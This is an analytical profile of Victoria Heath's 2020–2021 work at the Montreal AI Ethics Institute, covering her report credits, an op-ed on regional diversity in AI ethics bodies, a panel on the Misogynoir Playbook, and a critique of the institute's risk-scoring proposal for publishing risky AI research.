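# Victoria Heath's work on AI ethics and governance at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

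## Heath's role at the institute and in the State of AI Ethics reports

Victoria Heath is a researcher and writer on technology policy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a Canadian non-profit, published a number of her works in 2020 and 2021. She wrote almost all of them with colleagues, often with the institute's co-founder, Abhishek Gupta.

Gupta (1992–2024) and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) in 2018. Its stated aim, on its *About* page, is to give citizens, policymakers and business leaders enough knowledge of AI's effects on society to help shape it. The institute publishes a newsletter, *The AI Ethics Brief*, and a plain-language dictionary. It also runs public consultations, open workshops whose participants' comments go into written submissions to policymakers. In the institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025), Butalid recalled that in 2018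 policymakers and technologists dominated discussion of AI governance, and the people whose lives the systems would affect had no part in it. Gupta ran the institute while working as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, where he also sat on a responsible-AI board.

AI ethics is the study of how AI affects people's rights, fair treatment and share of power, with a focus on harms already occurring. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. MAIEI worked mainly in AI ethics, though its reports also covered some safety research.

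### Career and titles

According to her author profile on GISWatch, a digital rights site, Heath has a bachelor's degree in political science and history from Virginia Tech and a Master of Global Affairs from the University of Toronto. She grew up in Saudi Arabia, and her early research dealt with the Gulf, including Saudi women's campaigns for the right to drive and the place of gender in the United Arab Emirates' national AI strategy.

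Heath's jobs combined research with communications. She worked at the University of Toronto's Institute for Gender and the Economy and at MaRS Discovery District, a Toronto innovation hub, partly in "knowledge translation", which means making research usable by non-specialists. She then became Communications Manager at Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open copyright licences of that name. Her staff profile there, *Victoria Heath*, lists her as a volunteer researcher at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute during that job. Her biography in the institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) also lists the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, and Access Now, a digital rights group, among the organisations she had worked with. By then she was also managing the Moon Dialogs programme for the Open Lunar Foundation alongside her work at the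 institute.

Heath was a Researcher at MAIEI in October 2020 and January 2021, and had become Associate Director of Governance and Strategy by 24 March 2021, when she moderated a panel. She held a communications title at Creative Commons, but MAIEI's Director of Communications in both October 2020 and April 2021 was Mo Akif. It is unclear whether her work for MAIEI stayed unpaid. Gupta wrote in January 2021 that sponsorship from BCG Gamma and Borealis AI let the institute pay the people who made its reports, but he did not say who received the money.

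### How a report comes together

The State of AI Ethics reports began as a quarterly digest. Gupta introduced the first, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), as a "pulse-check" for researchers and practitioners who had to make decisions about AI for their organisations. The staff drew on the institute's newsletter and other research, and sorted the material into eleven chapters on subjects such as disinformation, labour, privacy and security.

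Most chapters have two parts. "Go Deep" contains summaries of research papers, often several pages long, and "Go Wide" contains summaries of news articles, usually a paragraph or two long. By 2021 Gupta was writing many of the news items to a fixed pattern: what happened, why it matters, and a comment headed "between the lines". One item in Volume 4, on a Massachusetts law about facial recognition, describes the bill, explains why requiring warrants might work better than a ban, and ends with praise for non-governmental organisations' influence on the drafting.

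The second volume, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), was the first to include outside guests. Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, wrote the foreword. She praised the reports for examining what organisations were actually doing at a time when much of the attention to the field produced "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible without changing anything. She also called the reports "mostly Western-focused", a fault they shared with most AI ethics initiatives. Gupta made a similar complaint about the field's discussions in his introduction, and he and Heath argued the point at length in an opinion article that year.

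The third volume, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), began naming the writer of each research summary as well as the original paper's authors, which helps considerably in tracing one contributor's work. The summaries in the first volume don't name their writers, and the second volume's contents list names only the original papers' authors.

### Heath's credits, volume by volume

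A university library record for the first report, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, lists Heath third of nine authors, after Gupta and Camylle Lanteigne (Gupta, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2020). The next three volumes include her on the page headed "full team behind the report". In Volume 5 (July 2021), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) listed her among the contributors it thanked instead of on the team page. The change may not have been specific to Heath, since Muriam Fancy, Alexandrine Royer and Shannon Egan, who had all been on the team page three months earlier, were also moved to the list of contributors. In Volume 6, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) did not name her on the team page or among the nineteen contributors it thanked.

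| Volume | Date | Heath's credit | Pieces with her signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | Third of nine authors | None (summaries unsigned) |
| 2 | October 2020 | Team member, Researcher | None in the contents list |
| 3 | January 2021 | Team member, Researcher | Summaries of "The Whiteness of AI" and of a paper on AI ethics in East Asia |
| 4 | April 2021 | Team member, Associate Director of Governance and Strategy | Summaries of "The Robot Made Me Do It" and of a paper on AI and the Global South; joint opening remarks to "Outside the Boxes" |
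| 5 | July 2021 | Thanked as a contributor | None in the contents list |
| 6 | February 2022 | None on the team page or in the thanks | None in the contents list |

According to the credits, Heath co-wrote four volumes, published over ten months, and contributed in some way to a fifth. This does not support describing her as co-author of the series up to 2022. The series continued without her. It resumed in November 2025 after a gap of more than three years, with signed essays instead of summaries. The institute's catalogue, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), now includes an eighth volume, dated November 2026, with 62 contributions from 91 people.

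### Reading a digest for its contributors' opinions

Quoting these reports as evidence of Heath's own views is risky, as the first volume shows. It opens with an unsigned summary of a paper on robot rights. "Robot Rights? Let's Talk About Human Welfare Instead" argues that debate over rights for robots distracts from the harm AI systems already do to people. The summary states this argument flatly, including the line that "real, present problems are being ignored for imaginary future ones". That line paraphrases the paper, though out of context it looks like the summary writer's own position on how much attention speculative risks deserve. Any of nine people could have drafted it, and according to a note in the front of the volume, the text mixes summary with "insights from the research staff" without marking which is which. I can't see a fair way to attribute the sentence to Heath or to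 Gupta.

Signed summaries are better evidence, because the summariser's voice can sometimes be distinguished from the source's. Heath's summary of "The Robot Made Me Do It", in Volume 4, is an example. The paper, by Yaniv Hanoch and five colleagues, reports an experiment on whether a robot can talk people into taking risks. The researchers gave 180 undergraduate psychology students, 154 of them women, the balloon analogue risk task, a standard laboratory measure. Participants inflate a balloon on a screen pump by pump, and more pumping indicates a greater appetite for risk. Each pump adds money to a pot, but the balloon may burst at any moment, and the participant then loses the money for that balloon.

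Some students did the task alone, others did it beside a silent robot, and a third group did it beside a robot that gave the instructions and urged them to keep going. The robot was Pepper, a medium-sized humanoid made by SoftBank Robotics. The students it encouraged pumped significantly more often than the others, burst more balloons and earned significantly more money. Students beside the silent robot behaved like students on their own. Students in those two groups adjusted their behaviour after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot carried on as before. Hanoch and colleagues took this to mean that the robot's encouragement seemed to override the students' own experience of the task.

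Heath adds her own comments to the summary in a few places. She notes that earlier studies found people took more risks when human peers were merely present. She suggests repeating the experiment but letting students interact with the silent robot beforehand, which might show whether familiarity would give it the same effect. She also relays limits that Hanoch and colleagues acknowledge, including a sample of mostly women of the same age and a focus on financial risk. She then asks whether a robot could also reduce risk-taking, and whether it would be ethical to use one to help a person stop smoking or drinking. She closes by saying that people already struggle to resist the bad influence of their peers, and that resisting a machine "may be even more difficult".

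That last step goes beyond what the experiment shows. None of the students did the task beside a human peer, so the results cannot establish whether machines or people exert more pressure. The robot looks weaker when compared with earlier studies, the only comparison available, since its mere presence had no effect. Students who followed the robot's advice also took home more money, so it is hard to call its influence negative without a further argument about settings where the odds are worse. Heath presents the idea only as a possibility ("may be"), and it is a reasonable worry to raise at the end of a two-page summary. It shows that she saw persuasion by machines as an ethical problem in early 2021, though it isn't a worked-out view.

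Three of the four summaries Heath signed deal with race or with regions outside the West, which fits her earlier research. This match would be stronger evidence if we knew that she chose the papers herself rather than being assigned them.

The best source for Heath's own argument in these years is outside the reports, in a chapter she wrote alone for a book on AI in the Gulf. *Women and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Heath, 2021) returned to the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy. At the time of writing, 27 countries and the European Union had coordinated national AI strategies, and by her account none made the inclusion of women, or gender more broadly, a strategic priority in its own right. She asked whether women's participation is vital to a country's success, security and prominence in an economy built on AI, and concluded that including women is a significant factor in developing,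 deploying and governing AI well. As a remedy she suggested "gender mainstreaming", UNESCO's term for considering gender at every stage of planning, carrying out and evaluating a policy. Her question concerns national advantage more than women's rights, perhaps because she was studying national strategies. She acknowledged that adequate data and theory on the subject did not yet exist, so her conclusion rests on a qualitative reading of research from several fields.

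### The Misogynoir Playbook panel

Heath also moderated the institute's public discussions. The first, in December 2020, featured contributors to Volume 2. The second, on 24 March 2021, was about the opening essay of Volume 3, "The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook" by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Moya Bailey coined the term "misogynoir" in 2010 to describe the combined racism and sexism that Black women face.

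Turner, Wood and D'Ignazio wrote the essay in response to Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team until December 2020. By their account, Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, covering their environmental harm, potential for misuse and lack of transparency. Google approved the paper in internal review, but its leadership then reversed the decision and demanded a retraction. When Gebru wrote to ask for an explanation, the company fired her. Google called her departure a resignation. The three researchers reject that description and see the episode as part of a centuries-old pattern.

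In the edited transcript, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook, explained* (2021), Heath asked the guests to define misogynoir and to go through the playbook step by step. They explained that it begins when a Black woman makes a contribution that exposes an injustice. People disbelieve that she could have made it, then justify their doubt and recruit others to share it, telling her that she must be mistaken. Next they erase the contribution from the record, and finally they put a different story in its place. Asked why the essay went so far back in history, Wood described Phillis Wheatley, an eighteenth-century poet whose contemporaries doubted that an African woman could write such verse, and Ida B. Wells, who gathered data on lynchings to show that the excuses for them were false.

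When Heath asked what the Gebru affair had exposed in AI ethics, Gupta answered that organisations fall short of the values they claim to hold, and that profit and the public good were in conflict. Heath asked Turner whether this was a moment of reckoning. Turner thought so, but added that diversity fellowships and cultural lunches would not solve the problem. Asked how everyone could play a part, D'Ignazio proposed "counterdata", which people collect about the powerful institutions that affect them. Gupta suggested citizen juries, which would bring affected people into the design of a system and keep inviting them back. Heath neither endorsed nor disputed either proposal.

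Some of her questions do carry a premise, though. She referred to Gebru's "firing", a word the essay used and Google did not. She asked how to secure justice without placing the burden on the people who suffer the harm, which assumes that the burden usually falls on them. She also told Turner that a passage on the long struggle for equal justice in the United States had "especially struck" her. In the transcript, she never presses the guests with an objection or puts Google's version to them. This is roughly what one would expect from a host whose institute had published the essay two months before, but together with the wording of her questions, it suggests that she broadly agreed with the essay.

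## The 2020 article on regional diversity in AI ethics

On 14 September 2020, a month before the second State of AI Ethics report, MIT Technology Review published *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes* (Gupta and Heath, 2020), an opinion article that Heath wrote with Abhishek Gupta. They argued that the organisations writing global guidelines for ethical AI drew their members from too few parts of the world. They wrote as "we" throughout, so the argument belongs to both of them, and the text doesn't show who contributed what. According to the author note, Heath was also a senior research fellow at the NATO Association of Canada.

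### The argument and its evidence

Dozens of global AI ethics efforts were under way in 2020. Most produced principles for developers, funders and regulators, recommending, for example, routine internal audits or protections for personal data. Gupta and Heath thought this work worthwhile and agreed that the field needed international definitions of ethical AI. But they observed that what people mean by "fairness", "privacy" and "bias", and what they expect of each, depends on their political, social and economic circumstances. The risks of AI also vary by place. They argued that a committee drawn mainly from North America and northwestern Europe would therefore write its own region's perspective into rules meant for everyone. They concluded that such standards would at best be meaningless and ineffective in every region, and at worst lead to more systems that perpetuate existing biases and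 ignore local cultures.

The article's example of the harm is Facebook's slow response in 2018 to misinformation in Myanmar that led to human rights abuses. An assessment that Facebook paid for traced the failure partly to the company's community guidelines and moderation policies, which took no account of the country's political and social realities.

The article gave two examples of ethics bodies with narrow membership. The expert advisory group for UNICEF's AI for Children project had no representatives from the regions with the highest concentrations of children and young adults, including the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The newly formed Global AI Ethics Consortium had no founding members from universities or research centres in the Middle East, Africa or Latin America.

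They linked this pattern to the concentration of AI research. Authors in East Asia, North America or Europe wrote 86% of the papers published at AI conferences in 2018. Fewer than 10% of the references in papers from these regions were to work from another region. North America accounted for 51% of the AI patents published that year.

Most of the remedies involve recruiting and listening to more people. Gupta and Heath recommended that companies engage users around the world when writing standards, and that advisory bodies give priority to people from low- and middle-income countries and from historically marginalised communities. They said that plenty of suitable experts existed and that many international organisations were not trying very hard to find them. As an alternative, they offered MAIEI's online meetups, which were open to anyone with an internet connection or a phone and had included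 a professor in Macau and a student in Mumbai. They praised the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, for recommending visa changes that would let researchers travel more easily. They also praised Masakhane, a grassroots network of African researchers working on machine translation for neglected languages.

### How well the evidence fits

The 2018 figures measure who does AI research, but Gupta and Heath are objecting to who sits on ethics bodies. The two may well be linked, since organisers tend to invite people they already know from conferences, but Gupta and Heath didn't show that they are. The figures also count East Asia among the dominant regions. Early in the article, Gupta and Heath describe the over-represented regions as "particularly North America and northwestern Europe", but later they list North America, Western Europe and East Asia. If Chinese, Japanese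 and Korean researchers already have a large share of the field, then either the field is less Western than the opening suggests, or a large share of research does not bring a matching influence over ethics guidelines. The second possibility would weaken the case for using research figures as evidence.

Two bodies out of dozens is a small sample, and they may be unusually bad cases. Later work on the guidelines supports the claim better. In a discussion paper on AI ethics, Vijayakumar notes that a Council of Europe tracker lists more than 450 documents setting out AI ethics principles. Several scholars have found perspectives from the Global South (usually low- and middle-income countries) almost absent from such documents, and Europe and North America have dominated their production.

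The Myanmar case shows that rules written without local knowledge can do serious damage. But these were one company's moderation rules, and the article does not show that a more varied advisory board would have changed them or that Facebook would have acted on its advice.

The article's reasoning also has a gap. Gupta and Heath wanted the field to agree on international definitions, but they also held that the key terms mean different things in different places. Including more regions would expose those disagreements without settling them. The article could have proposed a short common core with local rules built on it, or a procedure for deciding between conflicting views of privacy, but it does neither, perhaps for lack of space. The prediction that unrepresentative standards will be useless everywhere also seems too strong, since a requirement for routine audits could do some good wherever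 a regulator enforced it.

### Whether a seat changes who decides

Five months later, Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* that the field should worry less about including under-represented groups and more about redistributing power. Their argument bears directly on the article's remedies. They drew on earlier work about "participation-washing", in which a project gains moral legitimacy merely because somebody took part in it. They worried that people in the Global South would join AI development mostly in low-paid data work or in branch offices, while the profits and the decisions stayed elsewhere.

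Their evidence on research labs comes from a Georgetown University report on Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of the companies' 62 AI labs, 68% were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff were inside it. Chan and colleagues concluded that the labs abroad had on average half as many staff as the domestic ones, but those percentages imply less than a quarter as many. Only four of the labs were in Africa. Google recruited the director of its Accra lab, originally from Senegal, from Facebook's offices in California, and Microsoft recruited the director of its Nairobi lab from its research arm in India. Chan and colleagues found local people "sorely lacking" among both the leaders and the general workforce.

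They wanted companies to bring local residents into management and strategic decisions. They also suggested that governments treat AI as an infant industry, as South Korea did with electronics, by subsidising domestic firms, investing in education and infrastructure, and limiting how much foreign companies can profit. They admitted that such policies have failed in countries without enough skilled workers or state capacity. All four worked at North American institutions, which they named as a limit on their perspective.

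Most of this concerns companies and datasets, so applying it to ethics boards takes a fairly short extra step. An advisory board can let its members share knowledge, and it can also give them control over the outcome. Gupta and Heath's case depends mainly on knowledge. Somebody who knows Myanmar, for example, can point out that a moderation policy will fail there, and a seat is enough for that if the organisation listens. But Gupta and Heath also describe a history in which technology enriched the West while worsening inequality and oppression elsewhere, and they call the inclusion of non-Western countries the "best way" to avoid repeating it. This claim is about power, and advisory seats are weak evidence for it. The meetups are even weaker evidence, because joining an open discussion gives participants no say over any standard.

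Other scholars have made the same distinction. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) contrasted "inclusive AI governance", led by institutions in the Global North, with governance that people in the Global South develop for themselves.

### Heath's summary of Arun

Three months after the article, Heath returned to the subject on her own in *AI and the Global South* (2020), a summary of a book chapter of the same name by the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun. The institute reprinted the summary in Volume 4 of its reports. In his introduction to that volume, Gupta wrote that the chapter's subject was similar to that of his article with Heath.

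Arun (2019), in *AI and the Global South*, noted that "the South" first replaced "Third World" as a term for countries with a shared colonial past and similar development goals. Scholars have since widened it to cover many kinds of marginalised populations, so Arun writes of "Souths". In Heath's account, these populations include refugees in Europe and North America, and the term distinguishes the poor of India, Mexico or China from those countries' elites. The term still has no settled meaning. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners, whose definitions ranged from geographic regions to places with colonial legacies.

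Heath sets out four cases, each with a different route by which the harm arises:

- **Facebook in Myanmar.** A company in the North designed a technology that did harm when it was exported.
- **Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database.** Local elites were responsible. The software billionaire Nandan Nilekani helped to fund and create a mandatory system that has shut people out of welfare and helped the authorities to track undocumented migrant workers for deportation.
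- **Refugees in Europe.** Governments, and even humanitarian agencies, collect biometric data from asylum seekers, which can leave them more vulnerable even when the intentions are good.
- **Chinese surveillance technology in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.** This resembles the export of harm from North to South, except that the exporter is itself a Southern country.

Only the first case fits the 2020 article comfortably. An advisory board that invited Nilekani as its Indian member would have gained regional diversity but nobody who spoke for people cut off from welfare. An all-European board might still have had nobody who spoke for refugees in Europe. Arun classes China as a Southern exporter of harm, but in the article's figures it is part of a dominant region. Gupta and Heath had partly allowed for this by asking for marginalised communities to be included as well as poorer countries, but all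 their evidence was about geography. Arun's cases suggest that nationality is a poor guide to whose interests a board member will represent.

The chapter also offers a standard that doesn't depend on who takes part in the discussion. Arun holds that international human rights law sets a threshold that debates about AI must respect. One proposal would require governments and companies to assess the effects on human rights, and consult the public, when they design a system or take an existing one into a new market. Facebook would then have had to study Myanmar before expanding there, which is a more specific requirement than "meaningful engagement". The standard also partly fills the gap in the article, because human rights law gives regions a common minimum to build on.

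Heath relays some limits of this approach. Governments adopted most human rights agreements before today's technologies existed, and Southern countries often have fewer courts, regulators and other institutions that marginalised people can turn to for protection.

Nearly all of this is Arun's thinking. Heath made small additions, such as remarking that people already expect buildings to suit the society around them, so they should expect the same of AI. She did not object to the chapter or say that it complicated her own article.

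### The same criticism of the institute

Danit Gal's foreword to Volume 2 appeared within weeks of the article and called the institute's reports "mostly Western-focused". Gal thought people in the field were well aware of this bias but poorly equipped to correct it. She blamed digital divides, "colonial technology exports" and closed-door conversations, and doubted that any single organisation could solve the problem. She put her hope in a UN advisory body on AI cooperation, an effort MAIEI was taking part in.

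The next report, Volume 3, covered more of the world. Heath summarised Gal's paper on approaches to AI ethics in East Asia, and colleagues summarised papers on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, gig work in Africa, labour in the Global South and translation research on African languages. George Obaido, Kehinde Aruleba and Lauri Goldkind contributed an essay, "Is the Global South ready for an AI invasion?" Volume 4 included the Arun summary, Alexandrine Royer's summary of a paper by Chan and colleagues, and opening remarks on privacy by Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok.

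It is hard to say how much of this was a response to Gal. Gupta does not mention her criticism in his introductions to the two volumes, and Volume 2 had already included papers on decolonial theory and on the African philosophy of ubuntu. The focus shifted less than the contents lists might suggest. The news items still came mostly from American outlets. Volume 3 opened with the misogynoir essay, whose examples were American, and Volume 4 with one by the British historian Edward Higgs, who acknowledged that his essay mostly reflected the history and ideas of the West.

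### Representation in 2025 and 2026

The balance of AI research has shifted since 2018, mostly towards China. China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. China's share of AI patents in the index is 74.2%, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026). The index may count patents differently from the article's source, but North America no longer holds a majority. Chinese researchers published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States.

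The regions that most concerned Gupta and Heath have gained much less. Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.83% of AI publications between 2013 and 2024, as iAfrica reported from the same index, and the Middle East and North Africa together produced 4.27%. Governments have moved faster than researchers. Stanford HAI found that emerging economies adopted more than half of new national AI strategies in 2024.

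Membership of international bodies has changed far more. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists its 40 members' countries, which break down as follows.

| Region | Members | Countries |
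|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12 | Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany (2), Italy, Latvia, Poland, Russia, Spain, UK |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| East Asia | 4 | China (2), Japan, South Korea |
| South and Southeast Asia | 4 | India, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore |
| Middle East | 4 | Iran, Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
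| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| North America | 3 | Canada, United States (2) |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |

Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, the three regions with no founding members in the Global AI Ethics Consortium, hold 16 of the 40 seats. Sub-Saharan Africa alone has seven, or 17.5%, many times its share of publications, which confirms that research output is a poor proxy for membership. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. This is good evidence for Gupta and Heath's claim that organisations could find qualified people if they looked.

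However, the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance.

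The companies that build the most advanced systems remain concentrated in a few places. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, and companies produced more than 90% of the year's total. Chan and colleagues' objection therefore still applies, because the seats have spread much further than control over the technology. When the panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) said governments were making decisions about AI using evidence and perspectives "that do not necessarily reflect local realities". Gupta and Heath had made much the same complaint six years earlier.

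## The 2020 report on publishing risky AI research

On 18 September 2020, MAIEI released a report on publication norms, the shared rules on whether, when and how to publish research that could cause harm. The report lists Heath, Gupta and Camylle Lanteigne as its contacts. It resulted from the institute's public consultations.

### From workshop to submission

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute usually began a consultation when a government or another organisation published a policy document or asked for comments. It held one or two workshops on the subject, and staff added their own analysis to what participants said. The institute's *Public Consultations* page lists responses on Scotland's AI strategy, Canadian privacy law and a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, among others. The institute held at least eight workshops between 4 May and 5 July 2020.

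Participants' comments are easier to find in some submissions than in others. The institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), written for the US National Security Commission on AI, marks several points as coming from the workshop. For example, participants repeatedly asked how the government would choose which agencies would adopt the commission's advice first. The institute's *Submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Conversation on Intellectual Property* (2020) is less careful. It reports the belief of the institute's "community members" that Uber settled a dispute over a fatal self-driving car crash to avoid disclosing its data and model. It offers no evidence of Uber's motive, yet uses the belief to argue that an AI system cannot be an inventor.

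The title page of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) credits two workshops that the institute held with the Partnership on AI. The text never separates participants' ideas from the staff's or gives attendance figures, so readers cannot tell how much the public contributed.

The report is also the only one of five submissions from this period with Heath as a contact. The others include the institute's *Report prepared for the European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020) and its *Report prepared for the Santa Clara Principles for Content Moderation* (2020), which covers how online platforms remove and rank posts.

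| Subject | Workshops | Primary contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Publication norms | 13 and 20 May 2020 | Gupta, Lanteigne, Heath |
| EU white paper on AI | 27 May and 3 June 2020 | Gupta, Lanteigne |
| Content moderation | 17 and 25 June 2020 | Marianna Ganapini, Lanteigne, Gupta |
| Intellectual property | 5 July 2020 | Allison Cohen, Gupta |
| US national security | 23 September 2020 | Gupta |

One passage describes Gupta as "one of the authors of this document", so the three contacts were presumably the authors, though nothing shows which parts each of them wrote.

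### Why publication had become an issue

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generated unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would misuse it, for instance to mass-produce disinformation, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

This is called a staged release. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a project page with the same title as MAIEI's report, explains that researchers can observe the effects of a weaker system before they release a stronger one. They can also wait until safeguards are ready, or announce a release date so that others can prepare. None of these strategies is certain to keep a technology from malicious users permanently, but they make misuse harder and delay it.

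In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. According to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), some researchers mistakenly thought the requirement asked only for benefits, as a similar phrase does in American grant applications, and others thought it asked only for harms.

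Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath began their case with two examples of science that led to great harm, eugenics and the atomic bombing of Japan. One of their more modest AI examples was a paper that claimed to predict criminality from faces. They cited it to show that harmful work can get past reviewers, and wrote that researchers had pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw it. According to a later account by the Partnership on AI, a university press release had announced that Springer would publish the paper, but Springer replied that it had only considered the paper for a conference and had rejected it. If that is right, the existing process stopped the paper, and the case is poor evidence that journals need new filters.

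### The six recommendations

One recommendation would have every conference and journal require a broader impact statement. Another would have researchers publish their expected results, including social and ethical effects, before they start work. This borrows from psychology, where many researchers now publish their hypothesis and methods in advance so that they cannot manipulate the data afterwards to get a significant result. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute worried that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to think about consequences before a project begins, when they can still change the design.

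Three more recommendations concern how other people judge the work:

- **Decision tools.** Benchmarks or outside expert panels would set an acceptable level of risk. Publishers would record the papers they refused as too risky, with details such as the subfield and the authors' institutions, partly to check for discrimination.
- **A network of peers.** Researchers would assess the risks and benefits of each other's models. They would use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Reviewers might receive descriptions of fictional people and consider how a model would affect each of them.
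- **A new peer review process.** Reviewers would consider possible harm as well as scientific merit, and riskier papers would face stricter requirements.

The remaining recommendation, extra pages for negative results, concerns the quality of research more than its dangers. Journals rarely print failed experiments, so other researchers waste time repeating them.

The institute wanted peer review of AI research to use a category like the World Health Organization's "dual use research of concern", which covers life sciences work that is meant to do good but could easily be misapplied to do harm. Work in this category might need special authorisation or a longer review. But the institute also wrote that AI as a whole "squarely falls" under dual-use technology, and a category that includes the whole field cannot pick out the dangerous papers. The Partnership on AI made more progress the next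 year by listing features that should attract more scrutiny, such as techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable or let a machine impersonate people.

### The risk score

The most specific proposal in the report is a formula for deciding which papers need more scrutiny. It works in four steps:

1. Someone draws up a list of specific risks and gives each a weight according to how dangerous its consequences could be.
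2. Each reviewer picks the risks that apply to the paper and scores each one from 0 to 5 for how likely it is to happen.
3. For each reviewer, the weights are multiplied by the likelihoods, and the products are added up.
4. The publisher averages the reviewers' sums and compares the result with a threshold.

With *n* reviewers, the score is (1/*n*) × Σ (weight × likelihood), summed over every risk and reviewer. If a paper scores above the threshold, the publisher could reject it at once, send it to outside experts or publish it under much stricter conditions. The institute compared this with threat modelling in cybersecurity, where specialists rank vulnerabilities to decide which to fix first.

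The report contains no worked example, so this one uses invented numbers. Three reviewers assess each paper, weights range from 1 to 10, and the threshold is 20.

| Paper | Weight | Likelihood scores | Reviewers' sums | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot method with four mild risks (spam, biased wording, privacy leaks, energy use) | 2 for each risk | 4 for each risk, from all three reviewers | 32, 32, 32 | 32 |
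| Chemistry model that could help someone design a nerve agent | 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| The same chemistry model, with reviewers who disagree | 10 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 50 | 16.7 |

The chatbot paper exceeds the threshold but the nerve agent paper does not, because several mild and likely harms add up to more than one unlikely catastrophe, even though the catastrophe has the highest possible weight. Yet the report states elsewhere that understanding "tail risks", meaning rare but extreme outcomes, is critical.

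The report sets no limit on weights, so a publisher could give catastrophes far larger ones. With a weight of 1,000, the chemistry model would score 1,000 and fail. But if reviewers score in whole numbers, they cannot give a one-in-a-million chance a score between 0 and 1. Any paper would then fail if a single reviewer acknowledged a remote possibility of disaster.

In the last row, one reviewer is certain that the model is dangerous and the other two see no danger, so the average falls below the threshold, even though the first reviewer may be the only one who knows toxicology. This problem is easier to fix, because the publisher could send a paper to experts whenever any one reviewer's sum is too high.

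The formula has other faults. Reviewers can raise a score by splitting one harm into three. The formula also leaves out benefits, which the network of peers is supposed to weigh, so a cure for a disease and a trivial improvement would face the same threshold.

Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath conceded that the method might wrongly rate a dangerous model as low risk. They argued that stricter checks on every paper would be unrealistic given the number of papers. This is reasonable, since NeurIPS alone received more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020. They also suggested that publishers track false positives and adjust the method over time. But a false positive usually means a harmless paper flagged as risky, so counting false positives would not reveal the dangerous papers that got through.

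The institute's EU submission differed on proportionality, recommending that low-, medium- and high-risk AI systems all meet similar compulsory requirements. Papers usually don't hurt people directly, as products in use can. That might justify the difference, but neither document discusses it.

### Drawbacks and replies

The report lists seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms. Two are fairly minor: publication might slow down, and publishers might feel they were losing control over what they print. The other five objections are more serious, and the replies vary in quality.

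The report considered the risk that stricter norms might constrain innovation by leaving good research unpublished or unfunded. It said this could hurt new researchers in countries where the field is young, who may not know the norms. It replied that caution could produce better innovation, and that more rigorous work would help with AI's reproducibility problem, where other scientists repeat an experiment and cannot get the same result. This is a reasonable answer for the field in general, but it doesn't help a new researcher in a country with few AI laboratories, which is odd given what Gupta and Heath had published four days earlier.

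One objection to rejecting risky papers is that it might create a "black market" for research, with researchers releasing rejected work by other routes, where it would escape criticism. The report answers that most AI researchers belong to universities or companies and need respectable publications for their careers, so they would have little reason to do this. But OpenAI had announced GPT-2 on its own blog, and a company can gain a good deal from a release without any journal's approval. The report also undermines its own answer a few paragraphs later, when it discusses how publication makes bad research look legitimate. It notes that dubious studies from preprint servers, where researchers post papers before review, had received wide press coverage, which suggests that rejection doesn't keep risky work out of sight.

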